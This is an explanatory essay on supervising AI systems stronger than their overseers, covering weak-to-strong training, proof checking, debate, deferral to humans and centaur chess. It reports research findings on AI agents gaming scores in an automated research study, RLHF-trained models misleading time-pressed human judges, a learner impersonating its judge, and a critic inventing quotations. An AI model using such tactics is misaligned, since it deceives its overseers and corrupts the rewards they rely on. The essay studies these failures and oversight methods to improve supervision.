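Even truth may not stand out enough for the student to learn it. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets that each posed one of three problems: something else was more noticeable than truth, true and false statements were unequal in number, or some questions had no clear answer. They tested methods that use no labels and methods that train on easy questions in the hope that the student will generalize to hard ones. No method was reliable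 on any of the three problems, and combining methods helped only partly.

### Nearly closing the gap in 2026

AI agents have also searched for better training methods on their own. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a supervisor with half a billion parameters to train a student with 4 billion, again to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

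According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also recovered 94% of the gap in checking mathematics and 47% in checking computer code. Another method recovered 75% in mathematics but worsened results on code.

When Wen and colleagues tried one of the successful methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The method estimates where the supervisor is likely to be wrong and relies more on the student's initial opinion there. Sonnet 4's initial opinions, as the team extracted them, were too weak to correct many labels. The team tried only one simple way of asking for them, so a better one might work.

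The agents also tried to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer was usually correct and had the student choose it, ignoring the supervisor. In coding, another ran the programs to see whether they worked. The team caught and disqualified these entries.

### Measuring success without correct answers

The agents could improve their methods because a server compared every attempt with correct labels and returned a score. Someone supervising a system on questions that no person can answer would have no such score, and couldn't calculate the ceiling or the share recovered.

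The amount by which student and supervisor disagree is sometimes a good substitute. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student beats its supervisor by at least that amount. In Li and Cai's model, this works if the student could represent the truth perfectly, so that A is zero. Otherwise, the same disagreement can occur whether the student is better or worse than its supervisor. Li and Cai describe two possible worlds in which the supervisor's labels and the trained student are identical and only the truth differs. In one, the student's error is higher than the supervisor's (4.25 against 3.25), and in the other it is lower (8.25 against 11.25). An observer cannot tell which world they are in from any amount of unlabelled data.

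A few correct labels can be enough to decide how much weight to give each of several supervisors. Li and Cai show that the number needed depends on the number of supervisors, not on the size of the student. If no answer is larger than 1 in absolute value, 400 correct labels are enough to weight five supervisors with an expected loss at most 0.01 higher than that of the best weighting. The labels must also cover rare cases, because a random sample can miss the situations in which the supervisors differ most.

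## Can an advisor judge work better than its own?

An advisor who can't produce a correct answer can sometimes recognise one. Finding the factors of 8,633 by trying each prime in turn takes 24 divisions, but anyone who sees 89 × 97 can check it with one multiplication. Likewise, a surgeon who has never sewn a perfectly even row of stitches can still tell which of two rows is more even. If a learner trains on judgments like these, its performance depends on the advisor's skill at judging the work, which may be well above the advisor's skill at doing it.

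Suppose an agent and its advisor each solve any given problem 60% of the time. When reviewing finished solutions, the advisor approves 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts by the agent, the advisor approves 54 correct solutions and 4 wrong ones. A learner that reproduced only approved work would be right 93% of the time.

However, further training can make the learner worse if those 4 wrong solutions share a feature that always wins approval, such as a confident tone, because the learner may overoptimise for it.

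### Summaries that people preferred to human ones

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. A model first learned to imitate the summaries that people had written of their own posts. Paid labellers then compared nearly 65,000 pairs of summaries, and a reward model learned to predict their choices with the same two-option formula that T-REX uses. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the first model.

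A model that imitates human summaries perfectly should win about half of its comparisons with them. An imitator with about 13 billion parameters won 43%, while a model a tenth of that size, trained on comparisons between summaries, won 61%. A version of the comparison-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters won about 65%, even after a correction for its longer summaries.

Ordinary Reddit users wrote the summaries, and different people judged them. So the experiment shows that judgments can help a learner surpass the people it first copied, but not that the learner wrote better than its judges could have. The choice of judges also mattered. In an earlier project, labellers had rated a model's summaries highly while the researchers thought them fairly poor, so Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers closely until they agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the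 researchers agreed with each other (73%).

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) allows a more direct comparison between judging and doing. The judge, an AI model, solved 66.7% of a set of competition-style mathematics problems on its own. A more capable model, trained only on the judge's verdicts, started slightly below that level and peaked at 72.6%. Trained with an answer key instead, it reached 77.3%. The trained model therefore surpassed the judge's own problem-solving, but the judge's errors still held it back.

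### When a computer can check the work

Mathematics has a far more reliable way to judge work. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its checking program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The check isn't affected by fatigue or by how impressive a proof seems, and it doesn't require understanding why the proof works.

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Anthropic's model Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines long. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, endorsed it the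 next day, before anyone could have read all of it.

They could do this because they had to establish only four things, which the Chinese science news site 科学网 lists in *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026):

- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It came from Mathlib's standard definition, which experts in Lean and in number theory had already reviewed repeatedly.
- The code compiles. Dozens of researchers compiled it independently and got identical proof files.
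- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two separate tools compared them.
- Every step is valid. Lean's own kernel and several independently written checkers agreed.

Only the first of these requires humans to judge the mathematics, and they have to judge only a short statement, not the proof. An agent with such a checker can surpass its advisors as far as its ability allows, provided they state correctly what they want. If they get the statement wrong, the agent may prove something true that they didn't want proved, and the kernel will still accept the proof.

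The kernel also checks nothing except correctness. Alpöge and Claude's version of the proof in ordinary prose runs to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge published only a four-page note with the code. Mathematicians already know that the proof is right, but they will need time to understand its ideas.

### Work without a checker

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote.

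According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In these cases, people could still tell that the work was poor, so the quality of human judgment probably wasn't what limited the agents. A likelier obstacle is the time each verdict takes. A computer can check millions of short proofs or programs during training, while an expert may need days to review one research paper. A reward model that imitates the expert is much faster, but training against it risks overoptimisation. The experts' skill will matter more once agents write papers whose flaws are hard to find.

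Physicists describe the same boundary within their subject. Chandra and colleagues' agents solved nearly all of their 50 research calculations, but the team points out that a concrete calculation comes late in research, after somebody has chosen a good question. In their experience, agents that propose new problems dwell on details that people find uninteresting, and are poor at switching to a simpler and equally interesting problem when the first is too hard. The team has not measured this and says that other researchers may have had different experiences.

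### When the answer key is wrong

Even when a problem has a definite answer, someone has to supply the right one. To avoid errors by an AI judge, Chandra and colleagues had their agents give numerical answers, which a program could compare with the experts' solutions. But the answer key relied on those solutions, and the program at first marked some of GPT-6 Astra's correct answers wrong. The team also found two questions that didn't specify a convention, so more than one number was correct. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts who regraded other physics tests found broken evaluations there too.

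Errors in the answer key matter more as the agent improves. Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of questions, the agent's errors are independent of the key's, and the two give different answers when both are wrong. An agent that is wrong half the time is then right in only about one in twenty of its disagreements with the key, while an agent that is wrong 1% of the time is right in more than four out of five. As the agent improves, an advisor who has learned from experience that disagreement usually means the agent is wrong will eventually be mistaken, and won't be able to tell when from the scores alone.

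### Answers that learn to look right

Human raters can't always go back and check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model is trained to win the approval of people who have little time. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the method Stiennon and colleagues used.

One task was to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), choose between two answers to a question about it, and argue for the choice. The other was to write a program. The team trained a model with 7 billion parameters for each task. The reading model's reward was learned either from people's verdicts on similar arguments or from the preferences of users of a public chatbot comparison site. The team rewarded the programming model for writing programs that passed their two simplest tests, because a pilot study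 had found that people rely on a few simple tests.

The team then paid 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering to judge the answers in three minutes each, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs in ten minutes each. The judges earned more when they were right, and they didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges approved |
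|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from chatbot users | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. In the first case, the judges did worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tested them slightly more, so they weren't being lazy. A few gullible people can't explain the result either, because most judges got worse.

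The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less when it was wrong. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the judges' tests without having seen them. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, correctness improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

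The result probably differs from that of the summarisation experiment because the judging was harder. A labeller can compare a short post with two summaries of a few dozen words, but few people can check an argument against a 5,000-token passage in three minutes. The questions were within human judgment, since readers with no time limit supplied the correct answers. How well an advisor can judge therefore depends on the time and help available. The models were small by today's standards, and Wen and colleagues did not test more skilled judges.

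### Raising the judge's level with a critic

AI-assisted critique gives a judge less to check. A judge may lack the time or skill to check every step of a forty-step solution. If a critic says that step 17 is wrong, the judge can check that step and find out whether the error is real or the critic is bluffing.

Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, adds an incentive by having two AI systems argue opposite sides and rewarding each only for persuading the judge. The critic then gains by finding real flaws and the solver by leaving none. The scheme relies on false claims being harder to defend than to expose.

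*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested the idea on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A weaker model judged whether a stronger model's answer was correct after hearing either the stronger model's defence alone or both the defence and a critic. Adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models. In those pairings, the judge also approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. This matters for training because approving a wrong answer rewards an error.

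The other two pairings showed no benefit. In these, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without checking it. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. They also found that one critique brought nearly all of the benefit and that further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

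Kenton and colleagues went further and trained with debate. Without a critic, the learner's accuracy peaked at 72.6%, then fell while its reward kept rising. It had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions before training was a third complete. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, closing 45% of the gap to training with an answer key, and stayed near that level for much longer. This stability is more useful than the small gain in peak accuracy, because someone without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

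But debate needed careful restrictions. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time with long critiques that persuaded the judge. When the team weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply brought its accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead has the systems cooperate to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that a weak judge can verify.

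A critic that can tell whether a solution is correct may still fail to convince a judge. Kenton and colleagues trained one version of the critic to classify solutions as correct or incorrect, and it learned to do so accurately. They rewarded another version for convincing the judge of the right verdict, and it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or inconsistent.

### Human judges, with and without help

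*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports an experiment in which 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. By design, about half began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI that argued for one answer, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. Groups of judges who combined their answers by weighted voting did best, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. These improvements are real, but even the best groups would be unreliable supervisors, since guessing between two answers would give 50%.

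Replacing the people with AI judges gave mixed results. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall may be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19, is more favourable to AI judges. With debate, models imitating judges with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

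Help can also make people less watchful. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks related to overseeing AI. With the kinds of AI assistance they tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even where their overall accuracy rose. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system that rates teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. Overall accuracy can therefore hide a drop in how many of the agent's mistakes people catch, which is the loss that matters most for safety.

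### As the gap widens

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how debate depends on the abilities of the judge and the debaters. They rated language models' general ability on an Elo scale, like the one used for chess players. On questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but hardly better at winning debates. This is encouraging because it suggests a more persuasive debater need not overwhelm a competent judge. On another set of questions, more capable models were not much better in either role.

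They then estimated how well a weaker model could oversee a much stronger one, if necessary through a chain of models in which each oversees a slightly stronger one. With a gap of 400 points, at which the stronger player in chess is expected to score about 91%, the estimated success rate of oversight by debate was 51.7%, and it falls further for wider gaps. Adding models to the chain makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed, so three steps that each work 90% of the time succeed together only 73% of the time.

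## When does sending some decisions to a human beat both human and machine?

An advisor who has to check every answer from a stronger system will miss many errors. Instead, the machine can decide most cases itself and leave the rest to a person. If it hands over the right cases, the two together can make fewer mistakes than either would alone. This is simplest for questions with a correct answer, such as whether a patient has pneumonia. Deferring to a person about what they want raises other problems.

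*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) called this learning to defer. Earlier systems could also decline to answer, but only based on their own uncertainty. Suppose a program is poor at recognising melanomas that lack pigment. An earlier system would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the program should answer despite its uncertainty.

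### The rule for each case

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove what the best rule is when all mistakes are equally bad. Given the machine's data x about a case, it should defer if

P(person is right | x) ≥ P(machine's best answer is right | x)

Suppose there are 100 cases. The machine is right on 90 of them, and the person is right on 80% of any group of cases. The machine is weakest on 20 of the 100 cases and gets only 12 of those right.

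| Who decides | Machine's correct answers | Person's correct answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine decides all 100 | 90 | – | 90 |
| Person decides all 100 | – | 80 | 80 |
| Person decides 20 random cases | 72 | 16 | 88 |
| Person decides the machine's 20 weakest cases | 78 | 16 | 94 |

The gain over the machine alone is the number of cases passed on, multiplied by how much more accurate the person is than the machine on those cases. In this example, that is 20 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 4. If the person also found these cases hard and got only 10 right, the total would fall to 88, and the machine should have decided them itself.

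Engineers therefore have to estimate two probabilities for each kind of case, which requires past cases where they know both the correct answer and the person's decision. They can't safely skip this step by following whoever is more confident. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that, without further assumptions about how the person's and the machine's predictions are related, no way of combining them is both reliable and truly collaborative.

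Estimating the two probabilities separately can also waste the machine's abilities. In an example from Mozannar and Sontag, the person is always right on the larger of two groups of cases, and the machine can only separate answers with a straight line. If engineers train the machine alone, they get a line that compromises between the groups and fits neither well. If they train it to work with the person, it can leave the larger group to the person and fit the smaller one well.

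Their method adds "defer" to the machine's list of possible answers and minimises this loss:

loss = − log p(correct answer) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] · log p(defer)

With enough data and a flexible enough model, the resulting scores make the machine defer when the person is more likely to be right than the machine's best answer. For example, if the machine's best answer has a 70% chance of being right and the person has an 80% chance, "defer" scores 0.8 / 1.8 = 44% and the best answer scores 0.7 / 1.8 = 39%, so the machine defers.

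When some mistakes are worse than others, the machine should compare the expected loss from acting with the expected loss from asking. Suppose a wrong cut is as bad as losing 1,000 minutes of a surgeon's time, and asking the surgeon takes 5 minutes. If a robot is 99% sure, its expected loss from acting is 10 minutes. If the surgeon is right 99.9% of the time, the expected loss from asking is 5 + 1 = 6 minutes, so the robot should ask. But past cases may include few disasters or none, so these estimates are least reliable for traps.

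### When people make the final decision

Most experiments have used a different arrangement, in which the machine gives advice on every case and a person makes the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) combines the results of 106 experiments, nearly all of which used this arrangement. The meta-analysis covers 370 effects from 74 papers that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023.

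They measured each effect as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages in units of standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone:

| Experiments | Effect compared with the better of human or AI alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Human stronger than AI | +0.46 |
| AI stronger than human | −0.54 |
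| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 |

The gain for creative tasks rests on only 34 effects and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant. The overall loss is also less consistent than it looks, because, as Recchia and colleagues point out, the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023.

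One team in the meta-analysis tested people on several tasks with an AI that was right 73% of the time. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. With the AI they reached 69%, less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting every answer the AI gave. At classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and reached 90% with the AI, more than either achieved alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are better at judging when to trust the machine.

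These results are much more informative about advice than about deferral, because only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Those three produced four effects, with an average gain of 0.22. With so few effects, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.42 to 0.87.

### How radiologists misjudged advice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how experts use advice. They had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Sometimes the radiologists saw an AI program's estimated probability of each condition, and sometimes they saw the patient's clinical history, which the program never had. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the team measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced specialists.

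The program, an image classifier from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists moved their estimates towards its predictions, but their accuracy did not improve on average. The program's advice improved their accuracy when it was confident that a condition was absent, and made their accuracy worse when it was unsure. Having patients' clinical histories reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

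Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The first is giving the AI too little weight. They model a radiologist's estimate after seeing the advice as

log-odds after = b · (evidence from the AI) + d · (log-odds before)

The evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which the AI's prediction changes the odds. Someone who weighs independent evidence correctly has b = d = 1, but the best fit for the radiologists was b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. Suppose a radiologist thinks a condition is 20% likely, and the AI provides independent evidence that should multiply the odds by 16. The right estimate is 80%, but a radiologist with these weights arrives at 38%.

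Underweighting alone would not make advice harmful, because a small move in the right direction is still an improvement. The second mistake is counting the same evidence twice. Radiologists and the AI look at the same X-ray, but the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had already seen. For example, the AI might predict a 30% chance of a condition that 10% of patients have. Taken alone, that is a reason to worry. But if the radiologist has already noticed a shadow that usually leads the AI to predict 60%, then 30% is reassuring, and a radiologist who becomes more worried has moved the wrong way. The team estimated that the AI's prediction, taken at face value, pointed in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments.

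The team then calculated how best to divide the cases, given how radiologists actually behave. For cloudy areas in the lungs, a common finding, the best division involved radiologists in about half of the decisions when missing a case would be very harmful, mostly without showing them the AI's prediction. The AI decided the rest alone. If radiologists had weighed the evidence correctly, many more patients would have benefited from a radiologist who could see the prediction.

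Some radiologists use advice better than others. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the same experiment across 15 diagnostic tasks and found that average accuracy rose from 90.09% to 90.61% with AI. Radiologists who were less accurate alone tended to gain more. Among those of similar accuracy, the ones whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more, perhaps because they knew better when they needed help.

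### Newer systems and more practice

The pattern has persisted with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier meta-analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 effects where researchers had also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35). Results were better when people and AI divided the work, but the studies differed in other ways, so the division may not have been the cause. The team checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

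*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, shows why it matters whether clinicians using AI are compared with clinicians alone or with the AI alone. The clinicians' diagnoses were 75% accurate with their usual resources and 82% to 85% accurate with an AI system designed for collaboration. The AI alone was 90% accurate, but its lead over the clinicians who used it was not statistically significant.

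People might do better if experiments gave them a chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice, and never told participants the right answers. Only ten papers included such feedback. When the AI explained its advice but people got no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.3), though that gain could be due to chance. None of the studies deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between them might explain the result.

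Radiologists change how they use AI over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced a program that detects blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some still rejected about half, while others accepted nearly all. The radiologists may have learned that the program was reliable, or they may have become less watchful. When they diagnosed a clot that the program had not flagged, 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot according to both the radiologist and the program. Some of those diagnoses were probably wrong, although treatment may have dissolved some clots.

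People also don't have to weigh the advice themselves. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI models. Combining diagnoses from both was more accurate than using either people or AI alone, because the two made different errors. A group of advisors can outvote its members' mistakes for the same reason.

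### Why the gain shrinks as the machine improves

Deferring can only correct errors that the machine would have made. In the example with 100 cases, the machine makes ten errors. If it sent exactly those ten cases to the person, the person would get eight right, for a total of 98 correct answers. A machine that makes only two errors could gain at most 1.6 correct answers on average by deferring.

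Those errors are also harder to separate from the correct answers. Suppose the better machine sends the person 20 of the 100 cases, including both of its errors. The person gets 16 right, so the total is 80 + 16 = 96, below the 98 the machine would score alone. Sending only five cases that include both errors would give 95 + 4 = 99, but that would require narrowing the errors down to five cases in 100.

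*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online experiment in which members of the public judged whether statements were true, sometimes with a probability from GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. The best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and sent the statements it was unsure about to people. This policy beat full automation. Showing people the AI's probability for the statements they received barely improved the results.

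The team then calculated, without rerunning the experiment, what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best policy passed far fewer statements to people, and its accuracy was barely higher than the AI's alone. The calculation assumes that people respond to a given probability in the same way whichever model it comes from. Professional fact-checkers might also have improved accuracy more than members of the public did.

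Improving the machine can also make a helpful reviewer harmful. Suppose a person who reviews every answer corrects 60% of the machine's errors but wrongly overrules 5% of its correct answers. If the machine is right on 90 of 100 cases, the person corrects 6 errors and introduces 4.5, a net gain of 1.5 correct answers. If it is right on 98, the same person corrects 1.2 errors and introduces 4.9, a net loss of 3.7. People may also correct the machine less as its advantage over them grows. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) analyze seven clinical case studies and report a "dominance trap", in which a strong advantage for the AI could discourage people from correcting it.

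### What the person knows and the machine does not

However good a machine becomes, it will still make some errors because it lacks the information to avoid them. The psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example is a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema. The formula may be very accurate, but an observer who knows that the person has just broken a leg should overrule it.

Suppose 100 patients look identical in the machine's data, and 30 of them have a disease. The machine does best by calling them all healthy, which is right for 70 of them. A doctor who also asks about their symptoms might be right for 80, even if the doctor is worse than the machine on every other group.

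*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) gives a test for whether an expert is using information that an algorithm lacks. It groups cases that the algorithm cannot tell apart and checks whether the expert's judgments still predict the outcomes within each group. The groups where they do are the ones in which to use the expert's judgment. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) points out that experts can add information even when their own predictions are poor, so accuracy alone can fail to reveal what they know. In the X-ray experiment, radiologists gave higher probabilities to patients who had a condition than to those who didn't, even among patients with similar AI predictions.

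This advantage lasts only as long as the machine lacks the information. Radiologists usually have the patient's clinical history, for example, but privacy rules and practical difficulties make it hard to collect for training an AI. A program that had it could take over some of the cases that now need a radiologist.

Until then, the machine has to decide when to defer without the information that makes the person worth asking. It can learn that doctors often know more about a certain kind of patient, but not that a particular patient has a relevant symptom missing from its data. So a broken leg that is unusual for its group will go unnoticed unless the person can step in without being asked, as the humans in human-computer chess teams could at any move.

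## What did centaur chess show about human judgment beside a stronger machine?

In chess, a centaur is a team of a person and one or more engines, which are programs that search possible continuations and score the positions they lead to. Unlike a machine that hands over only selected cases, the engine advises and the person chooses every move, even when the engine is by far the stronger player. The results therefore test what human authority adds to a machine. Results run from 1998, when the best humans could still compete with computers, to the present, when they can't.

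### Advanced, freestyle and correspondence chess

Garry Kasparov proposed "advanced chess" after he lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. In León, Spain, in 1998, he played six games against Veselin Topalov, each using a PC. Kasparov (2010) recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the engines caught tactical blunders and a database supplied opening moves, which left the players free to plan. They tied 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. He concluded that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculation. But neither man played against an engine on its own, so the match didn't test whether a human with an engine plays better than the engine alone.

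Freestyle chess can test whether human judgment adds anything to a stronger machine, because it allows players to use any kind of help and also allows engines to play without a human. The largest series was the PAL/CSS tournaments, eight online events between 2005 and 2008. Each player had 60 to 90 minutes per game, plus a few seconds for each move.

In correspondence chess, players have days or weeks for each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use computers, and all the top players do.

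The human does much the same work in all three forms. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) lists ways a person can improve on an engine running alone. Before the game, the person can choose openings that suit the team or that the opponent's engine handles badly. During the game, the person can decide how long to think, have the engine search a critical line more deeply, compare several engines, and choose between moves that an engine rates equal.

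### The amateurs who won in 2005

The first PAL/CSS tournament attracted grandmasters with powerful computers, as well as two versions of Hydra, a chess supercomputer. Both Hydras went out before the quarter-finals. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), the winners were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, rated 1685 and 1398. They used three ordinary computers and four engines. They won the final 2.5 to 1.5 against a Russian grandmaster and a colleague rated above 2600.

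Kasparov credited their skill at making the computers look deeply into positions. In his words, "Weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone", and also to a strong human with a machine and a worse process. An interview in Communications of the ACM calls this "Kasparov's Law" and extends it to all cooperation between humans and machines.

That is a lot to conclude from one tournament. If two equal teams draw 60% of their games, each wins a four-game match about a third of the time. The amateurs, who played as ZackS, had also won earlier rounds, so they were clearly good, but later results make them look less exceptional. In a 2007 rating list of 118 freestyle teams, ZackS ranked 33rd, with a rating of 2616 after 65 games. The Rajlich team, which won two of the first six events, was rated 2740 after 62 games. At those ratings, the Rajlich team would score about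 67% against ZackS on average.

Vasik Rajlich, who led that team, was an International Master, the rank below grandmaster, and the author of the engine Rybka. His success suggests that knowing the machine well matters, as Kasparov thought, but it doesn't suggest that chess skill stops mattering. Grandmasters who were less familiar with computers often did badly. Raw computing power could also win, as it did in the second event, when a team driven by Hydra, the machine that had failed early in 2005, took first place.

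### The sixth tournament

In June 2007, 112 entrants from 30 countries played in the qualifier for the sixth event. About half let their engines play automatically. Mission Control, a copy of Rybka running on 32 processors with no human choosing its moves, finished first with five wins and three draws. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that five of the ten qualifiers were engine-only players. This roughly matched their share of the field, so human help gave no visible advantage at this stage.

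In the final, however, the Rajlich team won with 6 points out of 9, and three other centaurs shared second place with 5.5, according to Nickel (2007) in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. Mission Control came sixth with 4. Of the five teams that had qualified with an engine alone, four finished sixth or lower. The other, Flyingfatman, had switched to playing as a centaur and shared second place.

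Flyingfatman's win against Mission Control shows how a human could help. The team steered the game into a sharp opening in which White gives up material for an attack. Mission Control searched about 21 plies ahead on average (a ply is one move by one side). The attack depended on a sacrifice that paid off just beyond that distance, so the engine's search had not reached it when White played the decisive preparatory move. Two or three moves later the search reached it, and Mission Control resigned.

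In the final, every team knew its opponents in advance and could prepare for them, which was impossible in the qualifier. Nickel later wrote that centaurs did better in all-play-all events for this reason. But the advantage could be short-lived. Mission Control varied its play and drew when another opponent tried the same opening against it six rounds later.

Ten teams playing nine games each are too few to measure the size of the human advantage. The labels were also imprecise. Klosterfrau, one of the teams in second place, played only two of its games as a centaur and let its engine play the rest with a good book of prepared openings.

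### Comparing 850 performances with engines alone

In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan judged the moves instead of the results. He had a newer engine, Stockfish 4, analyse 850 performances by players in the PAL/CSS events. He compared these with 849 performances by engines alone from the same years, half from computer tournaments and half from matches by CEGT, a project that tests engines against each other.

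One measure was how often a player's moves matched Stockfish's first choice. The groups were the same size, so if they played equally well, each should have had about the same number of top places.

| Top places for matching Stockfish's moves | Expected if equal | Taken by freestyle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 8 |
| 50 | 25 | 42 |
| 100 | 50 | 85 |

The other measure was average error, which is how much worse the moves were than the best available according to Stockfish. On this measure, freestyle took slightly less than half of the top places, mainly because the CEGT engines did so well.

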